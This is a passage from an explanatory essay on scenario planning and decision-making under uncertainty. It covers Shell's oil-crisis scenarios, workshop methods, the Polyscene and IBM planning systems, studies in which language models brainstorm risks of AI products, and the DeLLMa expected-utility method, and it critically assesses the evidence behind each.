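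In September 1972, Wack's team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supply broke down around 1975, when the exporters were due to renegotiate an agreement on their share of the revenue. The B family assumed that there would be enough oil, and Wack used it mainly to show managers how much they would have to believe for that to happen. One B scenario needed three miracles. Oil companies would have to find huge new reserves in every region at once, exporters would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, and nothing could go wrong, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% for each region. With just three independent regions, the chance of finding enough in all of them would be 0.3³, or less than 3%.

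Managers found this interesting, but Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on it. In the next set of scenarios, he made the disruption the starting point. He compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend, and the scenarios became known as the Rapids. In two "phantom" scenarios, the crisis came 5 and 15 years later. The planners used them to estimate regret, the gap between a plan's yield in a given future and the yield of the best available plan. If Shell stopped expanding its refineries but demand kept growing until 1978, for example, its regret would be the profit on the fuel it couldn't supply.

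The planners also told each part of the business what the Rapids would mean for it. Exploration managers would soon lose most of their concessions, and refining and marketing would become a low-growth industry. The embargo came in October 1973, about two years earlier than the 1972 scenarios had assumed.

Wack concludes that Shell was prepared for the crisis, if not for its timing. His account is valuable because it includes the failures, but he was in charge and wrote it twelve years later. He says that the embargo convinced the remaining doubters, so it is hard to tell how much difference the scenarios had made by then. *Ghost in a Shell* calls much of the later writing about Shell's scenarios hyperbole. It also shows that Shell used the scenarios politically, first to warn Western governments about the exporters' cartel, OPEC, and later to promote a future in which oil companies still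 had a leading role. The dates are uncertain too. According to the archive, work on the Rapids began in 1971, but Wack presents them as the scenarios of 1973.

### The workshop method

Most organizations now write scenarios in workshops, where a small group of experts chooses the drivers and works out the stories. Suppose the owner of the shop holds one with her staff and her agent:

1. They name the decision at stake, which is whether to sign a ten-year lease on the larger unit next door.
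2. They list the driving forces that could affect it, such as wages, roadworks, a possible supermarket and the number of people who work in nearby offices.
3. They pick the two drivers that matter most to the decision and are hardest to predict. Wages matter, but the owner has a fair idea of how they will change. She picks the supermarket and the offices.
4. They combine two values of each driver, which gives four possible futures.
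5. They write a narrative for each one that leads from today to the end of the lease.
6. They work out the implications by asking how the lease would do in each future.
7. They choose signposts, observable signs that would show early on which future is arriving.

| Supermarket | Offices | Narrative in brief | Implication for the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't open | Full | Lunch trade grows until people queue in the street | Pays off quickly |
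| Doesn't open | Half empty | Trade moves from weekday lunches to Saturday mornings | Pays off only if the shop changes what it sells |
| Opens | Full | The shop loses groceries and keeps sandwiches | The extra space is mostly wasted |
| Opens | Half empty | The shop survives on bread and regular customers | Could close the shop |

A planning application for a supermarket would be a signpost, as would three months of falling sandwich sales. The table also suggests a new option, a lease that the owner can end after three years.

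This two-by-two design has the same form as the French test that Wack found unhelpful. He thought planners first had to separate what is uncertain from what is predetermined, which he used to mean events that have already happened but whose consequences haven't arrived yet. His example is heavy rain on the upper Ganges, whose water will reach towns downstream within days whatever anyone does. If the supermarket has already bought its site and hired a builder, the two scenarios without it are no longer plausible, and the workshop should spend its time on what the supermarket will sell.

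### What makes a good scenario, and why planners leave out the odds

Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, draw five criteria for scenarios from the literature on scenario planning. A story must be plausible and internally consistent to count as a scenario. It should also be relevant to the decision and challenge what the organization expects. The last criterion, differentiation, requires the scenarios in a set to differ in structure and not be variations on one story.

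The criteria don't include how likely a scenario is, and planners usually treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. One reason is that people who are told which future is most likely tend to plan for that one and forget the rest. Under deep uncertainty, planners may also have no good basis for assigning probabilities. A detailed narrative is also less probable than the outcome it ends in, as with the story of the shop's recovery by summer.

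But futures can be equally plausible without being equally probable, and someone with the money to prepare for only two of the four still has to choose which two. A vivid story can also make its future seem more likely than it is.

Shell didn't strictly follow the rule, although Harvard Business Review (2013) held that scenario planning there "has never really been about predicting the future". Wack calls the A family the most likely outcome and says that by 1973 his team knew prices would rise rapidly within the decade. Only the timing, the size of the increase and people's reactions were uncertain. The team built its scenarios around this forecast, and the forecast was probably what made managers pay attention.

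### Whether scenario planning improves judgement

In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (2026), Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, who work on the method, cite studies in which it led to more flexible strategies, broadened what participants considered important and increased trust between them. They add that it can help offset narrow thinking and overconfidence. But Abdelwahed and colleagues, citing a 2023 review of reviews by Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette, say the evidence that scenario planning counters such biases is mixed.

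Most of these benefits concern how people think and talk, and a manager can gain a broader view and still make the wrong decision. A direct test would give many managers the same decision, have a random half of them work through scenarios first, and score their choices against what happened. Such a test is slow and expensive when a decision's results take ten years to appear. Chermack and colleagues acknowledge that the method's mixture of analysis and imagination makes it hard to define and measure, though they also call its advantages proven.

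Scenarios can fail to influence decisions. Wade and colleagues read the public reports of 24 large Australian companies that have to assess climate scenarios. Most of the companies said little about how they had built the scenarios or what they had assumed, and only some reported a resulting change in investment or strategy. Companies could choose their own methods, so they could pick scenarios that suited them.

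At NASA's Johnson Space Center, a new director asked in 2005 for a twenty-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that accounted for the growing abilities of private companies and other countries. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders rejected them, partly because many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and wrote alternatives closer to what the centre already did. (SpaceX has carried NASA's astronauts since 2020.) González and Heracleous, who studied the case, found that one of the rejected ideas, a centre that links NASA with outside partners, gradually shaped the centre's strategy anyway. The rise of private spaceflight might have pushed the centre that way without any scenarios. One of the two has also worked at NASA for over thirty years, which gives the study unusual access but makes it less independent.

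### Polyscene: a search in place of a workshop

Abdelwahed and colleagues also point out practical limits of workshops: a group has time for only a few factors and three to five narratives, the participants' biases shape the result, and hardly anyone repeats the exercise when conditions change. Their program, Polyscene, automates the writing of narratives. An analyst describes the present situation, the actors and the events that could happen, and the program searches for sequences of events that qualify as scenarios.

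Each event has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which change the situation. Some events are actions by an actor who wants certain things, while others, such as accidents, have no actor. Planning programs normally look for a sequence of events that reaches a goal, but Polyscene has no goal. The analyst sets a budget c, the largest number of events a story may contain, and any situation that can result from c or fewer events is a possible future.

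The analyst also picks the drivers, as in a workshop. If out(π) is the combination of driver values at the end of scenario π, Polyscene looks for the largest set of scenarios in which

cost(π) ≤ c for every π, and out(π) ≠ out(π′) for every two scenarios π and π′

where each event costs 1. The result is one scenario for each distinct outcome that the events can reach.

Abdelwahed and colleagues demonstrate this with a simplified version of Shell's problem in 1972. The actors are an oil cartel, a country that imports oil, and the importer's ally, which has a hostile neighbour. At the start, the cartel is united, the region is at peace and the importer's economic capacity is normal. Five events can happen:

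- War breaks out between the ally and its neighbour.
- The importer resupplies its ally, which it can do only once there is a war.
- The cartel imposes an embargo, which requires a united cartel and an earlier resupply. It lowers the importer's capacity by one level.
- The cartel splits.
- The importer's economy grows, which requires a split cartel. It raises capacity by one level.

The drivers are whether the cartel is united and whether there is a war. Each of the workshop's criteria becomes a rule that the program can check.

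| Criterion | Rule in Polyscene | A story it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Each action serves its actor, answers another actor or leads to something that does; events connect; nobody goes round in circles | The cartel splits, war breaks out, the economy grows (nothing follows from the war) |
| Consistent | Facts that contradict each other never hold together | War, resupply, embargo, split (a divided cartel can't keep up an embargo) |
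| Relevant | Something the organization cares about ends up different | War, resupply (the importer's capacity is still normal) |
| Challenging | The drivers don't end as the organization expects | Any story that ends with a united cartel at peace |
| Differentiated | Only one story for each combination of drivers | A second story that ends with a split cartel at war |

Preconditions aren't enough to enforce the rule about consistency. The cartel is united when it imposes the embargo and still united just before it splits, so every event in that story is allowed when it happens. The contradiction appears only after the split, when a divided cartel has an embargo in force. The analyst therefore adds a constraint on the whole sequence, "always: if there is an embargo, the cartel is united", and the program checks it after every event.

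With a limit of three events, the model allows 14 sequences, including the one in which nothing happens. Ten contain a war or a split that leads to nothing. Two of the remaining four, the empty sequence and "war, resupply", leave the importer's capacity unchanged. The other two are "war, resupply, embargo", which resembles 1973, and "split, growth", in which the cartel breaks up and the economy grows.

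A fourth event makes another outcome possible. War breaks out, the cartel splits, the importer resupplies its ally and its economy grows. If the cartel splits before the war, the outcome is the same, so the program returns only one of the two versions.

The example shows how the rules work, but it does not show that the program would have warned Shell, because Abdelwahed and colleagues chose the events based on what happened in 1973. Shell's real scenarios were about exporters' revenues and the supply of oil, and the crisis in them did not start with a war.

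### Six countries and fifteen possible wars

The first case study covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The six countries form 15 pairs, and the drivers record whether each pair is at war, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 conceivable outcomes. The model has 65 types of event, taken from a standard classification for coding news reports. They range from public statements to sanctions, massing troops and military attack. Extra rules prevent sudden jumps. For example, a country can't start a war without earlier pressure between the two sides.

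A script set up the situation as of 1 January 2021. It classified pairs of countries as neutral, tense or hostile based on the tone of the previous week's news, and took facts such as alliances, borders and sanctions from prepared tables. With a limit of five events, the program found eight outcomes in about eight seconds. Together, these outcomes included wars between five pairs of countries.

| Pair | Situation on 1 January 2021 | War by 1 January 2026 |
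|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | Tense, each sanctions the other | Yes, from February 2022 |
| Iran and Israel | Hostile | Yes, strikes in 2024 and June 2025 |
| Iran and the United States | Hostile, US sanctions | Yes, 22 to 24 June 2025 |
| Iran and Ukraine | Hostile | No |
| Russia and the United States | Tense, US sanctions | No |

All three wars that broke out among these countries are on the list. Someone who picked five of the 15 pairs at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three.

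A random pick is a low standard, however. In the starting situation, exactly five pairs were either hostile or had sanctions between them, and they are the same five, so the analyst could have read the list off the input without running the program. The search added the stories and the combinations, such as a future in which Iran is at war with both Israel and the United States.

The stories fit real events less well than the outcomes do. In the one that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals for support to Iran, which the model lists as hostile to Ukraine. In the story with only an Iran–US war, Iran strikes first, whereas the United States struck first in June 2025. The definition of war is also generous, since it includes any exchange in which each side hits the other's forces or territory.

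### Four shipping routes

The other case study is about how trouble at the Suez Canal could affect a European manufacturer that gets parts from Asia. The model has 17 types of event, including blockages, attacks on ships, late deliveries and inflated orders. The drivers are whether the route is closed, whether shipping lines have diverted, and whether the manufacturer has stopped a production line. Abdelwahed and colleagues also ran versions for the Panama Canal, the port of Baltimore and the Strait of Hormuz, again starting on 1 January 2021 with five events.

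The program found three outcomes for Suez. In the first, the canal is closed and ships divert, as happened in March 2021 when the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground. In the second, the canal is open but ships still divert, as they did from December 2023 because of attacks in the Red Sea. The third, a closed canal with no diversion, didn't occur.

The program did not generate the stoppages that then occurred in January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production at European plants because parts and materials were late. In the model, a production line stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which cannot all fit in a scenario limited to five events. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that allowing more events could produce a stoppage. But their runs with six and seven events still found only three outcomes for Suez, so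 the program would need more than seven events, or the model would have to count a long delay as more than one late delivery.

The program left out stoppages, which are what a manufacturer most needs to prepare for, and that matters more than its hits. Three yes-or-no drivers have eight combinations, and four of those include a stoppage. Another is the expected outcome, in which nothing is wrong. The remaining three are closed, diverted, or both. The program returned all three for Suez and for each of the other routes, so it was certain to include any disruption short of a stoppage.

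The causes in the stories also differ from the real ones. In the scenario that matches the Red Sea diversion, ships divert because of a blockage, which the authorities then clear. The model includes attacks on ships, the real cause, but the program shows only the first story it finds for each outcome. A manufacturer that read this story might prepare for a delay of a week or two and watch for ships running aground, but the real diversion lasted more than two years. For Panama, the program again used a blockage, although the real cause was drought, and sent ships through the Strait of Magellan. The shipping company Maersk instead moved containers across Panama by train, which the model doesn't include as an event.

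### What hits like these prove

Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote both models after the events they were checking for, so they took several precautions against hindsight. The scripts read only data from before 2021, the news thresholds came from weeks in 2020, and the shipping events came from older research on supply chains. They used the *Ever Given* blockage to set the threshold for a closed canal, so they report that match but don't count it as a success.

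Hindsight can still enter through choices that the data don't settle. People in 2026 chose the six countries, which include both sides of all three wars. They also chose what each country wants, which events can lead to war and how many events to allow. The analysts allowed five events because that is the smallest number that can produce two wars in one story.

The lack of ranking also makes success easier, because nobody can score a set of unranked scenarios for calibration. The set fails only when something happens that isn't in it, so a larger set is less likely to fail, and one with all 32,768 combinations of wars could never fail. The number of outcomes left out therefore matters as much as the number of hits. In the conflict study the set left out nearly all of them, which counts in its favour, but much of this was due to the event budget. With a budget of seven events, the set grows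 from eight outcomes to eleven. A war between China and the United States was missing because it needs a longer chain of events in this model, and chain length is a poor guide to what can happen in five years.

Abdelwahed and colleagues say they compare the scenarios with later events to illustrate what the program would have shown on that date, not as a standalone test, which is a fair description. To test the program, they could freeze the model, publish its scenarios for the next five years, and have someone else list plausible wars from the same starting information. The program would need to include more of the wars that happen than the person's list does, without including many more that don't.

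The program still has uses that don't depend on hits. It applies the same rules to every story, and an analyst who disagrees can change an event and run it again in seconds. A workshop's assumptions are harder to find, because participants leave many unstated. But the biases that Abdelwahed and colleagues criticize in workshops move into the model, where someone has to decide that a cartel can split or that containers can't travel by train.

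### IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor

IBM built an earlier system that uses the likelihoods Polyscene leaves out. It works with risk forces, such as rising inflation or a shortage of skilled staff, and the causal links between them. *An AI Planning Solution to Scenario Generation for Enterprise Risk Management* (Sohrabi, 2018) presents the version that IBM first tried out internally. This version starts from risks already showing up in news and social media, and generates scenarios that explain them and describe where they could lead.

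Experts originally had to draw the causal links by hand, which could take thousands of hours. *IBM Scenario Planning Advisor* (Feblowitz, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which a language model reads reports and articles and answers questions such as "What does inflation cause?" People can correct the links it finds and fill in a questionnaire about how likely each one is, how much it matters and how long it takes. A planning program then produces hundreds or thousands of chains of events, and another program groups similar chains into a few scenarios.

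According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, IBM's system turns likelihoods into costs, so that a more likely chain of events has a lower total cost. A common way to do this is to give an event with probability p a cost of −log p, because adding these costs has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the price of flour rises and, if it does, a 50% chance that the shop's bread sales fall. Each event has a cost of 0.69, for a total of 1.39. A fire with a probability of 20% has a cost of 1.61, which is higher because the chain's probability is 25%. In Polyscene, the fire would have a cost of one and the chain a cost of two, regardless of which is more likely.

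A ranking helps a company that can't prepare for everything, but it favours the futures that the questionnaire's respondents already expected. IBM Research's *Scenario Planning Advisor (SPA)* also presents the tool as a way to imagine unlikely, high-impact futures. The planner keeps so many chains that it can include some of these, though the likely ones come first. IBM's system groups similar chains into scenarios after generating them, while in Polyscene the analyst decides beforehand which differences matter.

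Both check chains of events against an explicit model, which a language model writing scenarios directly doesn't do. Someone has to build the model, and IBM's main achievement is to make this faster. Feblowitz and colleagues report that more than 70 of IBM's finance teams had access to the system in 2020. A client estimated that the system could produce a model and ten scenarios in about 11 hours, compared with 3,800 hours for people. In a separate four-hour comparison, the system found 1,775 causal links in 293 documents, while experts found 34 in 22. Feblowitz and colleagues give figures for speed and volume, but none for how often the likelier scenarios came true or whether the finance teams made better decisions with them.

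## Language models tracing the consequences of new technology: the Futures Wheel study

Polyscene and IBM's system check every chain of events against a model that someone has built. The Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method that the futurist Jerome Glenn described in 1972, needs only pen and paper. A group writes one change in the middle of the page and asks what happens next. The group writes the answers around the change, asks the same question about each one, and then repeats the process with the new answers.

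Suppose the change is a new supermarket near the shop. In the first round, the shop sells fewer groceries. In the second, the owner cuts her weekly order from the wholesaler. In the third, the wholesaler stops delivering to the street, and the café next door loses its supplier. The owner might never have thought of the café if someone had just asked her what a supermarket would do. But the method doesn't test whether each step is likely, and every added step makes the whole chain less likely.

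Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, had language models fill in wheels for four AI products. The products range from mature to conceptual on a scale of technology readiness, which runs from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (in full use):

- a chatbot companion for lonely people (9);
- a soft toy that answers children's questions about science (7);
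- a griefbot, which imitates a dead relative based on old messages (5);
- a "death app", which matches people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying (2).

One chain of consequences began with the toy and by the third round had reached a general decline in young people's critical thinking, leading to "diminished innovation and weaker democratic participation".

### Six agents and thirty runs

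Each run used six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Each copy had a different attitude to AI: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. The researchers added these attitudes for balance, because in a pilot without them more than 90% of the third-round consequences were risks. Each copy saw only its own chains of consequences. In one run for the chatbot companion, the six copies produced 19 consequences in the first round, 60 in the second and 100 in the third.

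Each agent then sorted its third-round consequences into risks, benefits and unclear cases, and another model removed duplicates. The table shows the averages per run for the products with the fewest and the most.

| Product | Consequences | Risks | Unique risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI toy | 86 | 32 | 27 |
| Griefbot | 110 | 58 | 47 |

Fröhling and colleagues did 30 runs for each product. When they pooled the runs, the number of unique risks grew until about the 20th run and then began to level off. More runs of GPT-4.1 mini with the same instructions would therefore have added few new risks, but the model could still have missed many. For example, the agents produced almost nothing about the environment, although a specialist the researchers later interviewed pointed out that mass-produced toys would add to electronic waste.

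Some of the items described as "unique" also overlap. The model had instructions to remove only items with exactly the same meaning, and in one run it removed two of 27. The published list of 21 risks for the chatbot companion includes three versions of the same worry, that mental health gets worse and burdens healthcare.

### The comparison with people

To compare the agents with people, the researchers had 42 experts and 42 laypeople build wheels too. The experts included teachers for the toy and psychologists for the griefbot. Each person worked alone on a web page that led them through the same three rounds. Of each 42, 24 had no help and 18 could ask an AI for suggestions. Each product had six people in each of these four categories, the same number as in a team of agents, except that nobody built an AI-assisted wheel for the chatbot companion. The full comparison therefore covers three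 products.

For those three, a group of six people without help came up with 7 to 20 risks, and the groups with AI help came up with 13 to 33. The agents listed 26 to 32, so much of their advantage in quantity disappeared once people had help.

Then 170 other experts rated the risks the agents identified, and another 120 rated those identified by people, without knowing where the risks came from. They judged whether each risk was systemic, meaning it could spread at scale and seriously affect markets, public health, safety, rights or society as a whole. They also rated each risk from 1 to 5 on likelihood, severity, novelty and other qualities.

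| Product | Source of the risks | Judged systemic | Likelihood | Severity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI toy | Agents | 86% | 3.79 | 3.69 | 2.88 |
| | People | 68% | 3.71 | 3.44 | 3.11 |
| | People with AI | 54% | 3.46 | 3.26 | 2.75 |
| Griefbot | Agents | 78% | 3.71 | 3.68 | 2.95 |
| | People | 52% | 3.12 | 3.40 | 2.78 |
| | People with AI | 66% | 3.75 | 3.45 | 2.89 |
| Death app | Agents | 78% | 3.79 | 3.78 | 2.88 |
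| | People | 63% | 3.81 | 3.54 | 2.98 |
| | People with AI | 63% | 3.69 | 3.47 | 2.84 |

Fröhling and colleagues also report a larger gap, with 93% of the agents' risks being systemic, compared with 12% of the psychologists' risks for the griefbot. These figures apparently count whole risks, while the table averages individual ratings. By either measure, the agents' risks were more often systemic, except in the count of whole risks for the death app, where all seven that unaided experts listed were systemic.

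The agents' lead is partly due to their instructions. In the last round, they were told to give systemic consequences, with much the same definition that the raters used, and they wrote about things that happen "globally" or "at scale". A layperson's "sales could go down" may be a good prediction about the toy, but it doesn't meet that definition.

The other columns don't match the paper's summary that people's risks were less novel but more likely and more severe. The raters found the agents' risks more severe for every product. They usually rated likelihood about the same, but they rated unaided people's risks for the griefbot much less likely. All the novelty scores are close to the middle of the scale, and unaided people scored slightly higher than the agents for two products.

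To measure breadth, the researchers sorted the risks into six categories (political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal) and calculated

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln 6

where pᵢ is the share of risks in category i. H is 0 if all the risks are in one category and 1 if they are spread evenly over all six. For the griefbot, the agents scored 0.71, unaided laypeople 0.24 and the psychologists 0.20. The agents had listed lawsuits over digital avatars and conflicts between data laws, while nearly all of the people's risks were social. For the toy, however, the agents scored 0.42 and unaided laypeople 0.50. The agents therefore covered more ground for some products, though six psychologists are a narrow group to compare them with.

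### What the specialists threw out and what they added

Seven specialists, whom the paper calls domain leaders, also went through the risks for the toy, the griefbot and the death app in interviews. (Four of the seven were doctoral students.) They judged about three-quarters of the agents' risks to be systemic and gave five reasons for setting others aside:

- The risk applied to any AI product. One specialist dismissed data breaches because they "happen all the time".
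- The product couldn't plausibly cause it. Another doubted that griefbots could bring about a collapse of social cohesion.
- The wording was too vague, as in "changes in family values".
- The harm was to individuals or families and wouldn't spread through society.
- It sounded more like a benefit, as with the growth of international health services.

The specialists added 19 risks, many of them more concrete than the agents'. A child might tell only the toy about abuse, so no adult finds out. Children could grieve when a company discontinues a toy they love. Griefbots might take over practical tasks, such as arranging the funeral. The death app could create a grey market in drugs.

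Fröhling and colleagues conclude that agents should generate a broad range of risks and experts should judge them. The specialists' comments support this. Several said that a ready-made list spared them from starting with a blank page, and one found risks in it that she had never thought about in that way. But the experts' judgements varied a great deal. One specialist accepted 53% of the griefbot's risks as systemic and another accepted 78%, while for the death app the figures were 58% and 92%. If an organization hires only one expert to filter such a list, the result could depend heavily on which expert it chooses.

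### Ratings are not outcomes

All these scores are opinions about the future. Nobody checked whether any of the risks came true, and for the death app nobody could have, because the product was only a concept. The raters still gave its risks the same average likelihood as those of the toy, which was already on sale in a test version. They may have assumed that people would use the app widely, but they were asked only how likely the risk was to happen. A rating of 3.79 also isn't a probability, so its calibration can't be checked against later events the way a forecast's can.

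The raters saw each risk with its impact but not the steps that led to it, so they couldn't judge how likely each step was. An impact could also come about in other ways, but then the product might have little to do with it. This was one of the specialists' objections.

The wording may also have made the risks seem more certain. The prompts told agents to express each consequence "as a present certainty, not as a future possibility". This helps during the exercise, because each round takes the previous one as given. But the final list omits the conditions and earlier steps that led to each consequence, leaving statements such as "Trust in mental health systems collapses nationally". Fröhling and colleagues warn that readers could mistake such polished output for a validated assessment.

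Comparisons between agents and people are also weaker because different experts rated the two sets of risks. The researchers screened both groups of experts in the same way, but one group may still have rated more generously. They could have avoided this by mixing the risks and giving every expert some from each set.

The results may also differ for stronger models. In ten trial runs, GPT-5 produced an average of 122 consequences, compared with 81 for GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers chose the smaller model partly because GPT-5 cost about 75 times as much per run. The experts never rated GPT-5's risks, so it is unclear whether a stronger model would produce better risks or just more of them.

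### Whether generated scenarios start a useful discussion

Even a scenario that never comes true can be useful if it makes people think of something they would have missed. This was tested in six workshops using the Time Machine, a scenario-writing tool for beginners. Most of the 222 participants came from health and social care. Each group wrote a hypothesis about the future and picked up to four broad trends from a deck of 80 cards, which GPT-4 turned into a scenario with a list of its main challenges. After each scenario, participants answered yes or no to whether it had generated debate and whether it had contributed new ideas.

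| Workshop topic | Scenarios | Generated debate | Contributed new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and education services | 32 | 47% | 52% |
| Managing natural resources | 42 | 94% | 71% |
| Inequality | 26 | 73% | 50% |
| Challenges for hospitals | 35 | 84% | 79% |
| Digital services for older people | 52 | 77% | 69% |
| Reversing bad health forecasts | 11 | 82% | 100% |

Averaged over all 198 scenarios, about 77% of the answers were yes for debate and 68% for new ideas. The last workshop scored highest for ideas but produced the fewest scenarios. Its participants had started from a specific measure they wanted to try, which gave the model more to work with. The topics, participants and instructions to the model all changed between workshops, so the differences are hard to explain.

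No group worked with scenarios written by people, or with the trend cards alone, for comparison. Hospital managers who have just chosen four trends and argued about them may be ready to debate almost any scenario. People can also debate a scenario because it is wrong, and participants complained that these were too optimistic about technology. Many also wanted the scenarios to cover the next five or ten years rather than the distant future.

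A later experiment, *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026), did include a comparison. It simulated people with a stake in a chatbot companion, such as developers, users and regulators. Each could name others whom the product affects, and these joined the simulation too. The program linked everyone in a network of close clusters with a few connections between clusters, and passed ideas along the links. It then ranked the risks by the network position of whoever raised them. Risks raised by people who connected otherwise separate groups came first, on the theory that these people notice problems each group alone would miss.

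The researchers then had 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries build Futures Wheels in 11 teams. Some teams started from a list of these generated risks, and the others from a list that 45 AI practitioners had written. The teams with the generated list found more risks overall, including more systemic ones.

This is better evidence than ratings of the list itself, because it measures what people went on to produce. But there were only 11 teams, and a team that starts with systemic risks can easily add more of the same kind. The experiment also counted risks, so a team that listed ten far-fetched ones would score higher than a team that found only the two it most needed to prepare for.

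## Giving each future a probability: DeLLMa and a venture forecasting tournament

Scenario planners usually leave out probabilities, and the Futures Wheel study used ratings instead. The best argument for including probabilities is that anyone who chooses between plans already gives some futures more weight than others, and writing those weights down makes them easier to correct.

The shop's owner, for example, still has to decide whether to sign the ten-year lease. Suppose signing would bring these gains and losses in her four scenarios, compared with staying where she is (the numbers are invented):

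| Supermarket | Offices | Result of signing |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't open | Full | +$90,000 |
| Doesn't open | Half empty | +$20,000 |
| Opens | Full | −$30,000 |
| Opens | Half empty | −$80,000 |

If the offices are as likely to be full as half empty, signing gains an average of $55,000 without a supermarket and loses an average of $55,000 with one. Signing therefore makes money on average only if the supermarket has less than a 50% chance of opening. An owner who signs acts as if she believes the chance is that low, even if she tells her staff that nobody can know.

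If she says "40%" instead, an employee who has seen the planning notices can tell her that the figure is too low. She can also check her agent's record and adjust its next estimate if the events it gives a 40% chance happen 60% of the time.

### Expected utility

The standard way to use such weights is to take the action with the highest expected utility, which is its average value across the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, the expected utility of action a is

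EU(a) = Σ P(θ | C) × U(θ, a)

where θ is a possible future, or state, C is the available information, P(θ | C) is the probability of the state given that information, and U(θ, a) is the value of taking action a in that state.

With a 40% chance of a supermarket and a 50% chance of the offices, the four states have probabilities of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. Signing has an expected value of $27,000 + $6,000 − $6,000 − $16,000 = $11,000, and staying is worth zero, so the owner should sign.

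Utility doesn't have to equal money. The worst outcome could close the shop, which the owner wants to pass on to her daughter, so she may consider that outcome as bad as losing $150,000. Signing is then worth −$3,000, and she should stay. The probabilities are the same in both calculations, so two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about the lease.

### How DeLLMa does the calculation

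Few people do this before signing a lease, because they would have to list the futures, estimate their probabilities and put a value on every combination of future and action. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind Imagine-then-Plan) has a language model do all three. The user gives the system a goal, a list of actions and background material. In one task, a farmer in California wants to know which fruit will earn the most next year, and the background is a government report on the fruit market, with current prices and yields.

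1. The model lists unknown factors that could affect the goal, such as the climate and the avocado yield, with a few possible values for each.
2. The software combines these into states, each with one value for every factor. Eight factors with three values each would make 3⁸ = 6,561 states.
3. The model rates each value on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The software converts the words to numbers and scales them so that the probabilities for each factor add up to 1.
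4. The software draws 64 states at random, in line with these probabilities, and pairs each state with every action. The model ranks the pairs in batches of 32. It might put apples in a good year for apples above avocados in a drought. From these rankings, the software estimates a utility for each pair.
5. The software averages the utilities for each action and picks the highest. A simple average is enough, because likelier states turn up more often in the sample.

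In step 3, "continued drought" might be likely, "mild improvement" somewhat unlikely and "significant improvement" very unlikely. If the software converts these labels to 0.75, 0.45 and 0.05 (again, invented numbers), it divides each by their total of 1.25 to get probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%.

Step 4 uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. If two pairs have utilities u and v, the model sets the probability that the first ranks above the second at 1/(1 + e^(v − u)). This is 50% when the utilities are equal and 73% when the first pair's utility is one point higher. The software looks for the utilities that best fit the rankings.

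Each of these shortcuts has a drawback. The software treats the factors as independent, so it can combine a continued drought with a bumper avocado crop more often than the two would occur together in reality. Rankings also show which result is better but not by how much. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the gaps from how consistently one result beats another, so a result that is slightly but reliably worse can score as low as a ruinous one.

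The probabilities also don't depend on the action. That is reasonable for a farmer, whose ten acres won't affect the price of apples. But if the owner's decision to expand could deter the supermarket, she would need separate probabilities for the case where she signs and the case where she stays.

### The farm and stock tasks

The farm task used seven fruits and a report from September 2021. The right answer was the fruit with the highest price times yield the following year. The other task was to choose which of seven stocks to buy on 1 December 2023 and sell on 29 December, based on two years of monthly prices. Each task had 120 problems, which offered different selections of the seven fruits or stocks.

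Liu and colleagues compared DeLLMa with three simpler ways of using the same model, GPT-4. The first asked it directly, and the second asked it several times and took the most common answer. The third told it to list the unknowns, judge their chances and then decide, which is close to DeLLMa's procedure but leaves the weighing to the model. DeLLMa's accuracy was up to 40% higher than that of these baselines. When there were many options, the baselines often did worse than random choice. Liu and colleagues found that they tended to echo the tone of the background material without considering how things could turn out differently.

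They also compared DeLLMa with o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1.

| Task | DeLLMa, best result | o1-preview, asked directly | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 73.3% | 33.3% | about 30% |
| Stocks | 64.2% | 35.0% | about 30% |

These results rest on less evidence than 240 independent problems would provide. The 120 farm problems are all the possible selections of two or more fruits from the same seven, and they all concern the same year. The best fruit appears in 63 of them, so a system that picked it whenever it was an option would score at least 52.5%. The stock problems also all depend on a single December. The farm outcomes date from 2022, so they may have been in GPT-4's training data, though the baselines had the same advantage.

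The probabilities also seem to matter less than the rest of the procedure. In a smaller version of the farm test, GPT-4 was right 60.0% of the time with its own probabilities and 58.3% when all states had equal weight, a difference of two problems. Its probabilities were fairly close to the actual frequencies, differing by an average of about 6 percentage points. With their own probabilities, Gemini 1.5 also got two more problems right, and Claude 3 got ten more. Much of DeLLMa's benefit may therefore come from making the model compare the options under specific conditions.

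To check the rankings, Liu and colleagues and five volunteers judged 412 comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with them 68% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. But the goal in both tasks was to make money, so these comparisons hardly tested whether a model can judge what a person values.

All the models date from 2023 and 2024. Current models may choose much better when someone simply asks them, in which case DeLLMa would add less. Its other advantage, which doesn't depend on the model, is that the owner can read the list of states and change any probability she disagrees with.

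### A tournament in which nobody knew the outcome

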